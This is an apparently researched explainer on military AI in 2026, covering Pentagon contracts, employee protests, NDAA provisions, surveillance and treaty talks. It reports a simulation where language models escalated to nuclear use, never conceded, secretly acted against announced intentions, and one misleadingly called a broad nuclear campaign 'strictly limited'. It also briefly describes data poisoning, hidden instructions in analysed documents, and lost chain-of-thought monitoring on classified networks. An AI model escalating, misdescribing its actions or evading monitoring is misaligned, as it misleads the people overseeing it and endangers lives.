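Anthropic argued against autonomous weapons mostly on grounds of reliability, and some of its competitors' employees agree. A Google researcher told Nolan that the company sells general-purpose models, "not models that are specifically trained or evaluated for such purposes". The concern also applies to decision support.

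One objection is that a model learns from past examples, while an enemy uses decoys, jamming and new tactics to create conditions the model hasn't seen. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, add that AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. An experienced officer can roughly predict when a tired analyst will make mistakes, but not when a model will. A model trained for general tasks can also fail in more ways than one trained for a single military function.

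An adversary can also tamper with what a model reads. Developers train commercial models largely on public text, so an adversary could publish material designed to end up in the training data. It could also hide instructions in a document it expects an analyst to feed into the model. Khlaaf and West consider the risk greater because military versions share so much with commercial ones. They quote the US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, who warned that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use.

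Human reviewers miss some of these errors because they come to trust a system that is usually right. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. Operators may find a language model even harder to doubt because it can give a fluent reason for a wrong answer.

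Tests could reveal some of these problems, but only if they resemble the real task. Khlaaf and West compare such testing to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than certifying "vehicles" in general. AI developers often report scores on puzzles and other generic tasks, which are weak evidence of how well a model will pick out a missile launcher from conflicting reports.

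This part of the argument is persuasive, but it does not show that any particular military system is bad. The armed forces may have tested their systems on realistic tasks and kept the results secret, and part of the complaint is that outsiders cannot tell whether they have.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Simulations offer some public evidence of how models behave in a conflict. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, across seven kinds of crisis. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention, and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and occasionally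 a simulated accident replaced a model's choice with a more violent one.

The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level of escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% (once, by choice) |
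| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (twice, both through accidents) |

No model used any of its eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

Of the three models, GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour most when games had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and never beat another model. With one, it used them in every game and won 75% of the time. A tester who had seen only games without a deadline would have thought it the most restrained of the three. In one game, it chose a wide nuclear campaign on the last turn but described the strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident then turned them into all-out war. Such a calm description from an AI adviser could easily mislead a hurried reader.

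These results are a warning about testing more than a forecast of what a military model would do. There were only 21 games, so some of the most striking figures rest on one or two events. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of other details in those scenarios. The games had winners and losers, which may have led the models to treat them like board games. All three models are now old, and the Pentagon has not said that it wants a model to decide on nuclear strikes.

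The tournament had no human players, so it cannot show whether people would have been more careful. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models, which were even older than those in the tournament, were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the scenario.

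### How national security claims can lower safety standards

Khlaaf and West are mainly concerned with who decides how much risk is acceptable. They draw on the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the study of technological risk. Starr argued that engineers should measure a risk, but that in a democracy the public and its representatives should decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the ordinary risks of daily life.

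Engineers turn such decisions into required failure rates. One common scale has four "safety integrity levels". The lowest allows a safety function to fail between one in a hundred and one in ten times it is needed, and the highest at most one in ten thousand. Loosely applied to the 2,000 targets that US forces struck with Maven's help in four days of the war with Iran, the scale would allow between 20 and 200 failures at its lowest level and fewer than one at its highest. Maven has no published failure rate, so outsiders cannot tell which is closer to the actual number.

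No legislature has set a threshold of this kind for military AI. Khlaaf and West argue that developers have filled the gap with their own definitions of safety. One example is the "safety case", traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use in a defined setting. AI companies use the term for broader claims, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a failure rate or naming a use. An official familiar with the term may assume that the model has met the older standard.

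The race with China then becomes the reason to accept less evidence. If falling behind would be a disaster, almost any harm from an unreliable system looks small by comparison. Khlaaf and West point out that the nuclear engineers also faced an arms race, with the Soviet Union, and still set strict limits. They also think lower standards would hurt the military, because unreliable systems lead to failed missions and give adversaries more ways to attack. Civilian safety could suffer too, since regulators sometimes borrow military standards.

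Hegseth wrote in his January 2026 strategy that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, which came close to confirming their account. But the strategy also weakens their claim that technologists have taken over the decision, because Hegseth is a political appointee who answers to an elected president, and he made this choice openly. The stronger complaint is that Congress has not debated the choice. Armed forces also accept dangers in wartime that no regulator would allow at a power station, so a civilian limit cannot be applied to them unchanged.

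Safety researchers disagree about which dangers the lower standards allow. Khlaaf and West call fears about AI systems pursuing their own aims speculative, and say these fears help developers justify haste. Calling them speculative was easier to defend in April 2025, when models could do much less by themselves. Turner takes these fears seriously and thinks classified networks make the danger worse.

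Turner's argument concerns the "chain of thought", the working notes that many models write before they answer. Developers scan these notes for signs that a model is deceiving its users. On an isolated military network, Google's staff cannot see the notes, and the armed forces may have nobody trained to scan them. Turner does not want Google's engineers to read military secrets, so hopes the military will learn to scan the notes with help from government AI testers. The problem may be smaller at OpenAI, which says it keeps control of its safeguards and has security-cleared engineers working with the Pentagon.

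### Does caution cost lives too?

Supporters of faster adoption reply that people can also die because approval is slow. If a model would help a crew intercept a missile or recognise a hospital, every month of extra testing leaves soldiers and civilians less protected. They also argue that critics should compare AI with people rather than with perfection, because people make terrible mistakes in war. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

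Khlaaf and West reject any use of human performance as a standard for judging AI. They argue that AI fails so differently from people that an average is a poor measure of the danger. Writers on self-driving cars have criticised similar comparisons for excusing unreliable systems. But this position goes too far, because a commander who must choose between a model and an exhausted analyst has to compare them somehow, and it would be strange to ban a tool that reliably made fewer fatal mistakes.

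Comparing people's mistakes with a model's is harder than supporters of the comparison suggest, because the armed forces mostly use the two together. A more useful test is whether a team makes fewer serious mistakes with the model than without it, given the same task and the same time to decide. An average error rate can also hide mistakes shared by many users, since a thousand copies of one model may all misread the same decoy, whereas two analysts will usually make different mistakes.

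The argument about delay is strongest for defence against incoming fire, where hesitation causes immediate harm. It is weaker for drawing up target lists for a bombing campaign, because the attacker often chooses the pace. A general claim that speed saves lives does not distinguish between the two. Turner would allow missile defence, which suggests that at least some of the protesters would accept this distinction.

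### Letters, resignations and a union

Protests at DeepMind began before the Pentagon agreement. In May 2024, 200 employees, about 5% of the staff, signed a letter asking the company to drop its military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. In February 2026, as the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, Turner gathered about 250 signatures from Google's AI staff on a petition to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist. Dean had signed the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons, and Turner thought one person indispensable to Google would have more influence than a hundred ordinary engineers.

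Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and an internal review body. The body would have had seven seats, two of them for Google's cloud division, and could have delayed a contract by up to ten days. Managers could have overruled it, but AI staff would have learned of this in a yearly report. Hassabis told Turner to send the proposal to two senior policy staff. Turner says they never evaluated it.

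In April, Google employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified AI work. The Next Web counted more than 580 signatories, including 20 directors and vice presidents, and a researcher told Nolan that the total later reached about a thousand. Google went ahead and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. A thousand people is well under 1% of Google's workforce, but the rest did not necessarily approve. The researcher said many had not heard of the agreement because Google never clearly told them about it.

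Few people resigned. Turner published the essay in July, according to the OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), and at that time knew of only one other person who had left over the agreement, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android. Liguori followed in October. Dean left in the summer, but Turner found no public evidence that the Pentagon contract was the reason.

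Nolan reported that at least one senior OpenAI employee resigned over the February agreement and others protested internally. OpenAI soon got the Pentagon to add limits on surveillance. This was the employees' clearest success of 2026, though it can't be credited to staff alone because customers were boycotting ChatGPT at the same time.

Some of DeepMind's London employees are now trying to form a union, which would be the first at a frontier developer. As Nolan reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026), they want Google to:

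- stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI
- restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance
- set up an independent ethics body
- let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds

The widely reported 98% vote in favour included only DeepMind staff who already belonged to the Communication Workers Union. Later in May, Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*.

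A new British law has since made recruitment easier by giving unions a right to enter workplaces. In November, Google agreed to admit recruiters from another union, Prospect, to its UK offices (Stan, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, 2026). About 1,200 DeepMind employees will soon vote on whether a union should represent them, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026).

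Winning the vote might not give the union a say over military contracts. Google argues that employees can bargain only about matters such as holiday pay and hours. The argument has some force, because Britain's procedure for compulsory recognition has traditionally covered pay, hours and holidays. The union could still raise other matters, but Google could probably refuse to discuss them.

### When staff have had leverage

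Employees have the most influence when a company has little to lose by agreeing with them. In 2018 Google gave up Project Maven and, as Turner recalls, dropped its bid for a $10 billion government contract. No official was then threatening to punish suppliers that refused. In 2026 Google had just seen the Pentagon punish Anthropic and knew that OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to similar terms.

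Google had also become harder to organise against. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that the company shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after that protest. Layoffs across the industry have also made employees more cautious. Steinhorn, whose sources are mostly union supporters, says DeepMind may be an exception because its researchers are hard to replace and it has had no layoffs in years. Some of these supporters want to organise before AI can do more of their work.

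Employee protest can also make the Pentagon wary of a company. The New York Times reported in March that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven and because several of its researchers, including Dean, had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner, who had recruited Dean and others to sign, believes that this slowed the negotiations. If so, the delay lasted a few weeks at most, since Google signed the deal in April.

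Safety researchers outside the companies have even less leverage, and they do not always use what they have. At a conference in Paris in February, Turner urged the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI to support Anthropic publicly. Nearly everyone in the hall raised a hand in favour, and the organisers promised to poll the members. Turner says the poll never took place and the association issued no statement. This is Turner's side of the story. The association's director told Turner that there was too little time before the Pentagon's deadline, although the court case went on for months afterwards.

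Not all of the union's demands would change what the military can do. A right to refuse projects would let a worker like Liguori turn down a task she thinks is wrong, but Google could give the task to someone else. An independent ethics body could matter more if it had the power to block a contract. Turner's proposal did not go that far, and Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected its terms. Google could then have walked away from the deal, as Anthropic did, but that decision was up to Google's executives.

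## What do lawmakers and civil-liberties groups want written into law?

A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever AI model it bought and would outlast any one contract or defense secretary. In 2026 members of Congress tried to write one for military AI. A Senate committee approved rules on autonomous weapons and a ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The House mostly told the Pentagon to revise its own policy. Civil-liberties groups also want limits on the personal data that agencies buy, but the Senate committee offered them less on that than on weapons.

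### Why the rules travel in the defence bill

Lawmakers with proposals on AI try to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets policy for the armed forces and authorises their spending, because their colleagues will not want to block it. Most bills in Congress die without a vote, but the NDAA almost never does. Roll Call's *Senate clears fiscal 2026 NDAA* (2025) reported that the Senate had passed that year's version by 77 to 20, and that the NDAA was expected to become law for the 65th year in a row. The House had passed the bill a week earlier by 312 to 112, according to Roll Call's *House votes overwhelmingly to pass compromise NDAA* (2025).

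Most federal AI legislation passed since the release of ChatGPT has gone this way, according to Lawfare. LawAI counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 act. Many of them speed up adoption. Others order the Pentagon to write its own standards, for example by creating a committee of senior officials to make policy on advanced AI. Provisions of this second kind leave the hard choices to the Pentagon. Several of the 2026 proposals would have taken some of those choices out of its hands.

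AI rules can get crowded out of the annual defence bill (the NDAA) because it always passes, so lawmakers use it for many other issues too. In 2026, AI had to compete with arguments about the Iran war and weapons buying, which dominated the House committee's debate, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The House also attached an unrelated bill on voter eligibility, and members who cared only about autonomous weapons had to vote on the whole package.

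### How a provision reaches the final text

A provision usually starts as a separate bill or as an amendment in one of the two armed services committees. The full House and Senate then each pass a version, negotiators merge the two, both chambers vote on the result, and the president signs it. MeriTalk described this order in June, but Congress did not follow it.

The House committee approved its draft on 4 June by 44 votes to 12, after a 14-hour debate with some 900 amendments on offer (Mitchell and Timotija, 2026, *House panel advances $1.15 trillion defense bill after marathon debate*). Every Republican voted for it, and all 12 opponents were Democrats. On 30 June the full House rejected the terms of debate, 198–224. In July it accepted by three votes a second set that allowed 320 amendments, and on 22 July it passed the bill by 216 to 212. Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while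 measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026) described the vote on passage as mainly party-line.

The Senate Armed Services Committee considered its draft in closed session and approved it 18–9 on 10 June. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that on 14 July a motion to move towards debating the bill failed with 50 votes to 46, ten short of the 60 it needed. In December the House and Senate negotiated from the House-passed bill and the Senate committee's bill, so it seems the full Senate never passed a version. Senators outside the committee lost their usual chance to change the AI sections on the floor.

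A provision that nobody opposes can get through this process easily. Representative Richard McCormick proposed that the Army run a three-year trial of software that automatically checks how well the data in its AI systems is protected. The House Armed Services Committee included the proposal in a batch of amendments, *FY27 CITI En Bloc 1*, and section 234 of the December compromise is a pilot programme with nearly the same title.

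Contested proposals need a powerful sponsor. On 8 June, Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, and Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, introduced a bill on autonomous weapons. By 10 June, the Republican majority had accepted most of it into the committee's draft, along with large parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, the Arms Control Association reported. Without Reed's involvement, the committee could more easily have ignored four other Democratic proposals.

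### What the Senate committee approved on autonomous weapons

The draft would put the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons into statute, so only Congress could loosen it. The review currently rests on a directive that a defence secretary can loosen alone, and Trump ordered a rewrite of that directive five days before the committee voted.

The committee kept the directive's requirement that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has never had a clear definition. It then listed what a system must have:

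- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or end the attack
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge
- records of which targets the system selected, and by what logic
- compliance with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy

The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Senate Armed Services Committee described the review as covering "autonomous weapon systems and AI capabilities" in its summary of the bill. If "AI capabilities" includes targeting software, the law would cover decision support, which the directive largely leaves out.

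Senator Kelly contributed the idea of "ultimate human responsibility". *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) described the idea's purpose as keeping people in authority over lethal force. Under the committee's wording, systems should let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

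A commander who launches fifty drones towards an enemy column can take responsibility for whatever they hit without controlling any single attack. The phrase is useful mainly for answering the excuse that the software was to blame. The list of technical features does more to keep a person involved before anyone is killed.

Jamming often cuts the radio link to drones in Ukraine as they near the target, which is where autonomy helps most. The law would rule out such drones if it required a live link through which an operator could stop the attack, but would allow them if a timer or a geographic limit counted as a method of termination. Much of the law's effect would depend on this choice, which Congress would probably leave to the Pentagon's regulations.

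How a law defines an autonomous weapon matters just as much. One U.S. Senate bill in 2026 defined it as a weapon that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further human involvement. Because of the "or", the definition could cover a missile that homes in by itself on a target a pilot chose. The directive excludes that missile because it counts a weapon as autonomous only if it both selects and engages targets. A ban would have to use this narrower definition to avoid outlawing weapons that armies have used for decades.

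In the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and provides for a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. It also orders a department-wide system for using AI agents "at scale and speed", as well as security standards for them. Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton added a study of whether soldiers lose essential skills when AI does the work.

It is also unclear who would do the testing. The draft gives the job to the Pentagon's operational test office, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

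### The House version

The House draft, the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, had two main sections on the subject, a framework for deploying AI models rapidly and an update of policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems. In the update, the Pentagon would have to consider many of the same issues that the Senate's rules address, but it would decide what to do about them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, welcomed the Senate's approach to autonomous weapons. It wrote in *Senate NDAA draft strengthens human oversight of autonomous weapons* that the House had failed to strengthen human control of these weapons. ARI had earlier asked for clear standards on testing AI. The group supports ambitious military use of AI but wants Congress "to set the rules of the road", as it wrote in response to the House draft.

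When the president has already ordered a policy update, a law requiring the same update adds only a list of things to consider and a right for Congress to ask what happened. It has one advantage over the Senate's approach, which is that the Pentagon can correct a mistaken rule quickly.

### Nuclear launch

The Senate committee's clearest prohibition would bar AI from making a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" under any circumstances. Members of both parties had proposed the same ban in 2023, and nobody in the Pentagon has publicly asked for AI with that power, so the military would lose little under the rule.

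The harder questions concern the steps before the final decision. An AI system might judge whether a radar signal is a missile, estimate where it will land, rank the possible responses and recommend one. A president with ten minutes to decide would still make the final choice, as the law requires, but would rely largely on the system's account of events. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would also have banned AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee left out that provision.

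There is a reasonable case for leaving a ban on AI in nuclear planning out of the law. Software has helped plan nuclear strikes for decades, and a broad ban might prohibit programs that make a plan more accurate or flag an error. A narrower rule could forbid AI from recommending nuclear use while allowing it to process sensor data, though a warning can be hard to distinguish from a recommendation.

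| Proposal in 2026 | What it would do | What the Senate committee did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Slotkin, AI Guardrails Act | Ban three military uses of AI, including nuclear launch | Adopted a nuclear launch ban |
| Gillibrand, Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Among other things, keep AI out of nuclear targeting | Left the targeting ban out |
| Schiff, HALO Act | Give a human commander the final say, require records, protect whistleblowers, limit some nuclear and surveillance uses | Adopted record-keeping, with weaker language on surveillance |
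| Kelly and Subramanyam | Ultimate human responsibility for force | Adopted substantial parts |
| Coons and Reed | Put reviews, testing and human judgment into statute | Used it as the basis of the draft |

Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout* describes Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations bill. Just Security called the senators' bills one of the first serious attempts in Congress to put safeguards on military AI, but found gaps in how they protect civilians.

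### Fixed limits or flexibility

Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator and former CIA analyst, thinks some decisions should stay with people even if AI would make them better. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) calls them "too risky and too consequential for machines to decide". More reliable models would not weaken this argument, but Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons would no longer apply once a model was good enough.

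Defence officials worry that rules that seem sensible in Washington could fail in a war. Townhall (2026), citing Reuters, quotes a senior defence official who warned that overly strict limits in AI contracts could "threaten military missions". The official wanted flexible access to AI because of China, Russia and the rapid changes in drone warfare. The concern applies more strongly to a statute, because Congress cannot grant a commander an exception overnight, as a supplier might.

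That is an argument for careful drafting more than for having no law. Congress could let the secretary waive a limit in an emergency and require a report within days. It also passes a defence bill every year, so a bad rule need not last long. But a waiver that is easy to get can make a limit a formality, and Congress would need the records to see that this had happened.

A lawmaker can distrust the Pentagon and still not want companies to set policy. Writing limits into law would address both concerns, and might have prevented the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic if the company had thought the limits strict enough.

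Enforcement is the weak point of these proposals, because American judges rarely agree to hear challenges to military operations, and a person hurt by a faulty targeting system abroad would have little chance of suing. Congress would have to rely on reports, inspectors and its control of funding. As a small example of funding control, two sections of the Senate draft limit travel funds for the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael's post. Committees often use such limits to obtain overdue documents, and nothing in the two sections' headings connects them with Anthropic. Neither section appears in the research title of the December compromise.

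*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreement between Congress and the Pentagon. That disagreement may explain why Republicans accepted some of the Democrats' text.

### Protection for suppliers

Congress did much less about the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Only one of the hundreds of section titles in the Senate draft mentions retaliation, and that section concerns tenants of privatised military housing. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) does list section 812, on requirements for information about supply chain risk, and a section on competition in buying AI. Another section would add alternative models to the Pentagon's generative AI platform.

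More competition would give the Pentagon less reason to threaten any one supplier, but it would not help a company the Pentagon had already decided to punish.

Congress could pass a short amendment to the 2018 supply chain law that either requires evidence of hostile intent or foreign control for a designation, or states that declining a contract term is not evidence of risk. Either change would address the appeals court's reading, under which the supplier's motive is irrelevant. The Pentagon could object that an honest supplier may still build something dangerous to rely on, but it would not need a designation to refuse to buy that product.

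Lawmakers can protect suppliers from retaliation without letting them decide policy. For example, a senator could believe that the military should never accept Anthropic's two exceptions, but also that it should not punish the company for asking for them.

### How lawful data becomes a profile

Suppose a military office wants to know whether a protest outside an air base is likely to grow. It buys location records from a data broker, who got them from advertising in ordinary phone apps. The records list the places and times for each phone, which is identified by a code and not a name. The office finds 4,000 phones that were near the gate during the protest.

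A model then identifies where each phone is kept overnight, usually its owner's home, and matches the address to public property and voter records, which links most of the phones to names. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) found that four places and times were enough to single out 95% of people in a set of 1.5 million phone users.

Next, the model adds public posts, political donations and the other places each phone has been, such as a union hall, a clinic or a church. It identifies phones that often travel together. Finally, it produces a list of likely organisers and a page on each person, with a guess at their views and role in the protest.

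The office may lawfully hold all the data used in the profiles without a warrant. Compiling the 4,000 profiles by hand, at two hours each, would have taken one analyst about four years.

The profiles would also contain mistakes. If the model matched 95% of phones to the right person, it would still wrongly record 200 people as having attended a protest. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*, by Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, warns that models misread context, especially in languages other than English, and can therefore mark harmless people as threats while missing real ones. The fiscal 2026 act requires intelligence agencies to track how well their AI performs, including whether its use is lawful. This requirement may expose a model that performs poorly, but it does not forbid agencies from building the profiles with one that works well.

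### What the groups propose, and the government's answer

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Brennan Center have long asked Congress to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. Their preferred bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, passed the House in April 2024 by 219 to 199, with members of both parties on each side. The Senate never voted on it.

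The groups rely partly on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location history from a phone company. The groups argue that if an agency needs a warrant to demand such records, it should not be able to avoid that requirement by buying similar ones.

Government lawyers read the case differently. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, told Congress that it did not think the ruling required a warrant for data sold on the open market. It also said its staff needed special permission to search the location data of phones in the United States, and had received it five times in two and a half years.

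The Biden White House also objected that the 2024 bill would deny American agencies information that foreign governments and private companies could still buy. This is a fair point about the bill's limits, since brokers could keep selling to other buyers. A broader privacy law would protect people from both the agencies and the brokers. But a foreign government cannot arrest someone in Ohio or put them on a watch list, so it makes sense to hold American agencies to a stricter rule.

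A purchase rule would stop the example at its first step, but not if the office began with public posts or with records that another agency already held. AI makes a limit on use more important than it was in 2018. Congress could model one on a clause that the Pentagon accepted in OpenAI's contract in March, which bars deliberately tracking Americans with purchased data. A similar statute would cover Google, xAI and every later supplier, and the Pentagon could not easily call it unworkable after accepting the clause.

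The Senate committee's draft is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' bills, according to the Arms Control Association. In October, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, was still urging lawmakers in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* to add "robust guardrails" to the bill.

### The December compromise

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) announced that Roger Wicker, its Republican chairman, and Reed released the negotiated bill on 8 December. The research and procurement titles of U.S. Congress' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) keep several measures on AI and autonomy, including McCormick's pilot programme, autonomy requirements for unmanned ships, a call for a plan on army formations built around drones, and standards for autonomous weapons that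 shoot down small drones. These measures mostly help the military adopt the technology.

The Senate committee had put its rules on human judgment, nuclear launch and incident records in a later title, on cyber and AI. The announcement did not list which of those rules the negotiators had kept, weakened or dropped. The committee's June wording is therefore evidence of what it wanted, not of what the law will require. Committee approval does not guarantee that a measure will survive the negotiations. *US-Israel integration measures dropped from defense bill, sources say* (Zengerle, 2026) reports that the negotiators removed plans for closer ties between the American and Israeli militaries.

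When it was released, the bill still needed a vote in each chamber and Trump's signature. A December finish is normal, since Congress has on average completed the bill 45 days into the fiscal year, which starts in October, and often later. Congress could also override a veto, as it did when Trump vetoed the fiscal 2021 bill.

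## What do humanitarian organisations and other states ask for in international talks?

Humanitarian organisations and roughly a hundred governments want a treaty on autonomous weapons, because an American statute would not bind Russian, Israeli or Chinese forces. They had hoped to start negotiating one in 2026, but in November states meeting in Geneva agreed only to spend two more years on a text that may or may not be binding. Even a strict treaty would probably not cover the most common way frontier AI contributes to lethal force, which is by recommending targets for a person to approve.

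### The legal duties in an attack

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, governs every attack, regardless of the software used to plan it. The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts many of its main rules as customary law, which binds all states.

Under the rule of distinction, forces may attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. A school is a civilian object unless the enemy is using it for military purposes. If there is doubt, the protocol requires commanders to presume that it is not being used that way.

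Even when a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test depends on what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand, not on how many people died. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but somebody also has to judge how much destroying it would help the campaign that day.

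The duty of precaution requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. AI could help them meet this duty, for instance by comparing every target with recent satellite images, but it could also produce targets faster than staff can check them.

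A state is responsible for violations by its forces and may owe compensation. Criminal guilt is harder to establish because a war crime generally requires someone to have attacked civilians intentionally or knowingly, although some courts have accepted recklessness. Commanders can also be guilty if they fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. An honest mistake is usually not a crime, though the state may still have broken its duty to check the target.

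Human Rights Watch has long warned of an "accountability gap". If an autonomous weapon kills civilians in a way nobody intended or foresaw, there may be nobody to convict. Defenders of these weapons can reply that ordinary weapons also cause accidents for which nobody goes to prison, and that a commander who launches a weapon without knowing what it will do has already failed to take precautions. This reply holds only if investigators can find out what the commander knew.

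### Two bans, and limits on the rest

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a formal role under the Geneva Conventions, wants a treaty that bans two types of autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. The bans would cover weapons that target people directly and weapons whose operators cannot predict the outcome of using force, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

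The ban on targeting people is partly a moral demand. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, warned in August 2026 that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line", according to The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*. The ban also has a practical purpose, because a sensor may not detect that a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender and is therefore no longer a lawful target. But targeting people and targeting objects are hard to separate fully, since a drone allowed to attack trucks will also kill the people in them.

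The ban on unpredictable weapons could affect frontier AI more. Spoljaric said in 2024 that "opaque machine learning algorithms" must not control force. Developers cannot fully explain why a large model gives a particular answer, so a strict reading of the ban would keep such models out of any weapon's decision to fire. A looser reading would allow them if tests showed the weapon behaved consistently in the conditions where commanders planned to use it.

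The ICRC has proposed that the remaining weapons be used only under human supervision and with limits on the types of target, the area and duration of an attack, and the presence of civilians. An anti-missile gun on a warship could meet these conditions fairly easily.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups formed in 2013, also wants bans and rules to guarantee meaningful human control. Its members include Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) called for a treaty "to ban and regulate these weapons". Both also worry about the weapons' use by police and border forces, which the law of war mostly does not cover, and Amnesty's concerns have included less-lethal weapons such as those that fire electric shocks.

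Their positions on decision support are less settled. The ICRC has argued that software should help people make legal judgments without replacing them. Human Rights Watch examined the Israeli military's digital targeting tools in 2024 and warned that faulty data and crude estimates could lead to unlawful attacks in Gaza. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, included "AI in the targeting cycle" in her complaint about the Geneva result. But all these organisations' main treaty demand concerns weapons that attack without a person's approval, so none has a proposal for decision support as developed as the ICRC's two bans.

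That order of priorities is understandable, because a campaign needs a demand that diplomats can put into a treaty. A rule that "no machine may choose to kill a person" is much easier to write than one on how carefully an officer must read a screen.

### Three places to make rules

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. It has separate protocols on particular weapons, and a new one would bind the states that accept it. Although the parties decide by consensus, they banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely, and campaigners treat that ban as a precedent. But blinding lasers had little military value, whereas armies in Ukraine and elsewhere badly want autonomous drones.

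The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so a few opponents cannot block a resolution, but its resolutions are not binding. In December 2023, 152 states voted for its first resolution on autonomous weapons, with four against and 11 abstentions. The 2025 resolution passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). It urged the experts in Geneva to finish the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations", as Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) described it. The 156 votes in that headline were cast earlier, in the Assembly's disarmament committee. In autumn 2026 the committee vote was apparently 163 in favour, going by the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

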